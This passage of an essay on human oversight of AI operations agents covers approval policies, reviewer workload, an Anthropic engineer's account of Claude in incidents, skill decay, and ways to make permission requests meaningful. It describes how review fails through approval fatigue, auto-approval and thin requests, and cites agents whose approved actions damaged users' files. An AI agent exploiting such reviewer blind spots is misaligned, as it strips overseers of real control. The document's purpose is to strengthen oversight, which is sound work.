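Reviewing everything quickly is the worst of the four policies, although it looks the most thorough in an audit log. If a quick look caught only 13.6 percent of errors, as in Anthropic's test, the loss would be about $415,000. Checking only the high-loss requests takes less than half the time and leaves about a third of the loss, but it depends on sorting the requests correctly. If someone labelled a wrong high-loss change as low-loss, that one mistake would cost as much as 25 ordinary errors.

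The last row assumes that 90 of the low-loss requests belong to a few common types, such as restarting one copy of a service. People examine each type once, outside the shift, and set conditions that the deployment tool checks every time. The table assumes these conditions stop half of the errors. Under this policy, a mistake in a condition affects every later use. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a study of permission systems that found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation. Approved types therefore need an expiry date, and a person needs to examine a sample of cases afterwards.

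Even 48 proper checks are more than the engineer can manage without long delays, because requests do not arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and each check takes exactly ten minutes, the average wait before a check begins is, in the long run,

wait = 10u / (2(1 − u)) minutes

where u is the share of her time that the checks take up. With 20 requests per shift, the average wait is under four minutes. It is about eight minutes with 30 requests and 55 minutes with 44. During an outage that costs $500 a minute, the 55 minutes alone would cost $27,500. A team should therefore plan for a reviewer who is idle for a good part of the shift.

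*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the related point that reviewers have limited attention, and harmless requests use it up too. It compares a guard that asks a person five times with one that asks hundreds of times. The second may be less safe, despite seeming safer, because the reviewer is used to clicking "approve" by the time the dangerous request arrives. This is a thought experiment, but the decline from 17 to 5 percent in Anthropic's test is consistent with it.

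### What engineers still do better

Alex Palcuie keeps Anthropic's services running and previously did similar work at Google. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at a London conference in March 2026, he described using the company's model, Claude, during real incidents. He said he now often consults Claude before his monitoring dashboards, but that it cannot replace the engineers on call. His account is one person's experience, and newer models have appeared since. It still deserves weight because his employer sells the model and has little to gain from advertising Claude's limits.

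Palcuie considers Claude superhuman at gathering evidence. On New Year's Eve, one of Anthropic's models began returning server errors. Claude traced them to a fault in image processing, then noticed that each failing request contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending these requests. Claude then found roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same way, most still unused, and concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie said he would have reported a software bug and not alerted the abuse team.

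Claude was much less reliable at deciding what the evidence meant. Anthropic's servers cache intermediate results for each prompt so that they don't have to reprocess the whole text for every new word. If the cache is lost, they have to reprocess many prompts at once. On Palcuie's graph, requests double when the errors begin. Claude repeatedly interpreted this as a surge in demand and advised adding servers, when the cause was the lost cache. Palcuie had corrected it six or seven times. Written instructions fixed this case, but he expected Claude to confuse correlation with cause in others.

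The payment incident could mislead an agent in the same way, because checkout's retries also look like extra demand. Palcuie recognizes the pattern because he has seen the outage many times. He warned that a new colleague would immediately believe Claude's explanation. A reviewer with little experience may therefore give approval without exercising independent judgement.

Experienced engineers also know why a system is the way it is. Claude can draft a readable incident report from chat messages and meeting transcripts, but Palcuie finds that it settles on a single root cause too quickly. It lacks background such as why a team never tested its backup database. Anthropic's engineers ask it to mark every uncertain passage as a task for a person, and they do not treat the report as official until someone has resolved every task. Without such review, he said, wrong accounts spread through the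 company, and a later agent may treat them as fact.

### Skills that fade

Palcuie is unsure how engineers will keep these abilities. He asks what an engineer has learned if Claude finds the error and suggests the rollback, and she approves it. Junior engineers used to learn on easy incidents, which agents take over first, so they may face a major outage without ever having chosen a rollback themselves. This is Bainbridge's argument applied to a job where automation is new enough that most senior engineers still learned by hand.

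Engineers can quickly lose practice when an agent handles most incidents. Suppose eight engineers share 96 incidents a year, or 12 each. If an agent handles 90 percent of them, each engineer gets about one a year, usually a hard one. This problem grows as the agent improves, which is why Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in operator training.

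Palcuie also fears that engineers will lose the motivation to fix underlying faults. Companies often put a small team on call for an important service so that the people it wakes have a reason to fix those faults. If an agent restarts the service every night without waking anyone, the team loses that reason. A team can counter this by tracking how often the agent repeats each repair and assigning an engineer to any fault that keeps returning.

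Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. An on-call team could replay old incidents in a test environment, or have engineers write down their own diagnosis before they open the agent's. If the team already reserves one in ten incidents for engineers as a comparison group, those incidents also serve as practice. Independent diagnosis takes time, so it is poorly suited to urgent incidents. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators performed worse with a computer aid, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

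Training should also go beyond runbooks. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a problem. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies. For example, a trainer could show an engineer the graph of rising payment requests and ask which single query would distinguish real demand from retries.

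### Whether a human in the loop is more than a formality

A reviewer who stops only one dangerous command in seven provides little protection. But Claude Code users, who reject only 3 percent of individual permission requests, reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval. People may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so the 39 percent does not measure how many errors they catch. It does show that people push back when asked about something they understand and care about.

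Reducing the number of requests is the most direct improvement. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that a sandbox cut Claude Code's requests by 84 percent. A sandbox is an isolated area where the agent may act without asking. The same cut would leave about 19 of the 120 requests in the example, which one engineer could check properly in just over three hours. Operations agents would probably gain less, because a repair has to change a live service outside the sandbox.

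The remaining requests have to show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the actions had been approved automatically, often because the alternative was answering hundreds of requests. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

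A request to roll back the payment service should include the results of the dry run and the memory graphs for the old and new releases. *JustDiag!* (2026), a diagnostic tool, presents its answer with the evidence, the alternative causes and the remaining uncertainty. Its developers still warn that engineers may trust it too much and spread a wrong diagnosis. The agent chooses which evidence to present, so the engineer should be able to run at least one query of her own.

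Checking also has to be quick enough to be worth doing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) states that "verification must be cheaper than uncritical acceptance" and cites experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people engaged more with the task when checking took less effort or the consequences of an error were more obvious. A holding action can give the engineer time to read by limiting the harm from the outage in the meantime. The book cautions that nearly all of its evidence on human oversight predates agents that work for long periods.

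The power to refuse has the least evidence behind it because none of these studies varied it, but the reasoning is simple. If a manager judges the on-call engineer only by how quickly service returns, she takes a risk by refusing a doubtful repair but not by approving it. The company that He and colleagues studied measured its success in finished changes, so every refusal counted against the target. A law or policy that requires a human approver does not remove this pressure. A team can reduce it by giving the engineer a safe alternative to approval, such as keeping the holding action in place and calling a colleague, and by not penalizing a reasonable refusal that turns out to be wrong.

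A team can copy Anthropic's method to measure whether its reviewers catch errors. It would occasionally insert wrong requests that the deployment tool will never execute, and count how many the engineers refuse. Bainbridge opposed artificially raising the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. The team should therefore tell engineers that such tests exist, keep them rare and never run them during a real outage. If engineers catch few of the planted errors, the team should look at how many requests they receive and what information the requests show before it blames the engineers.
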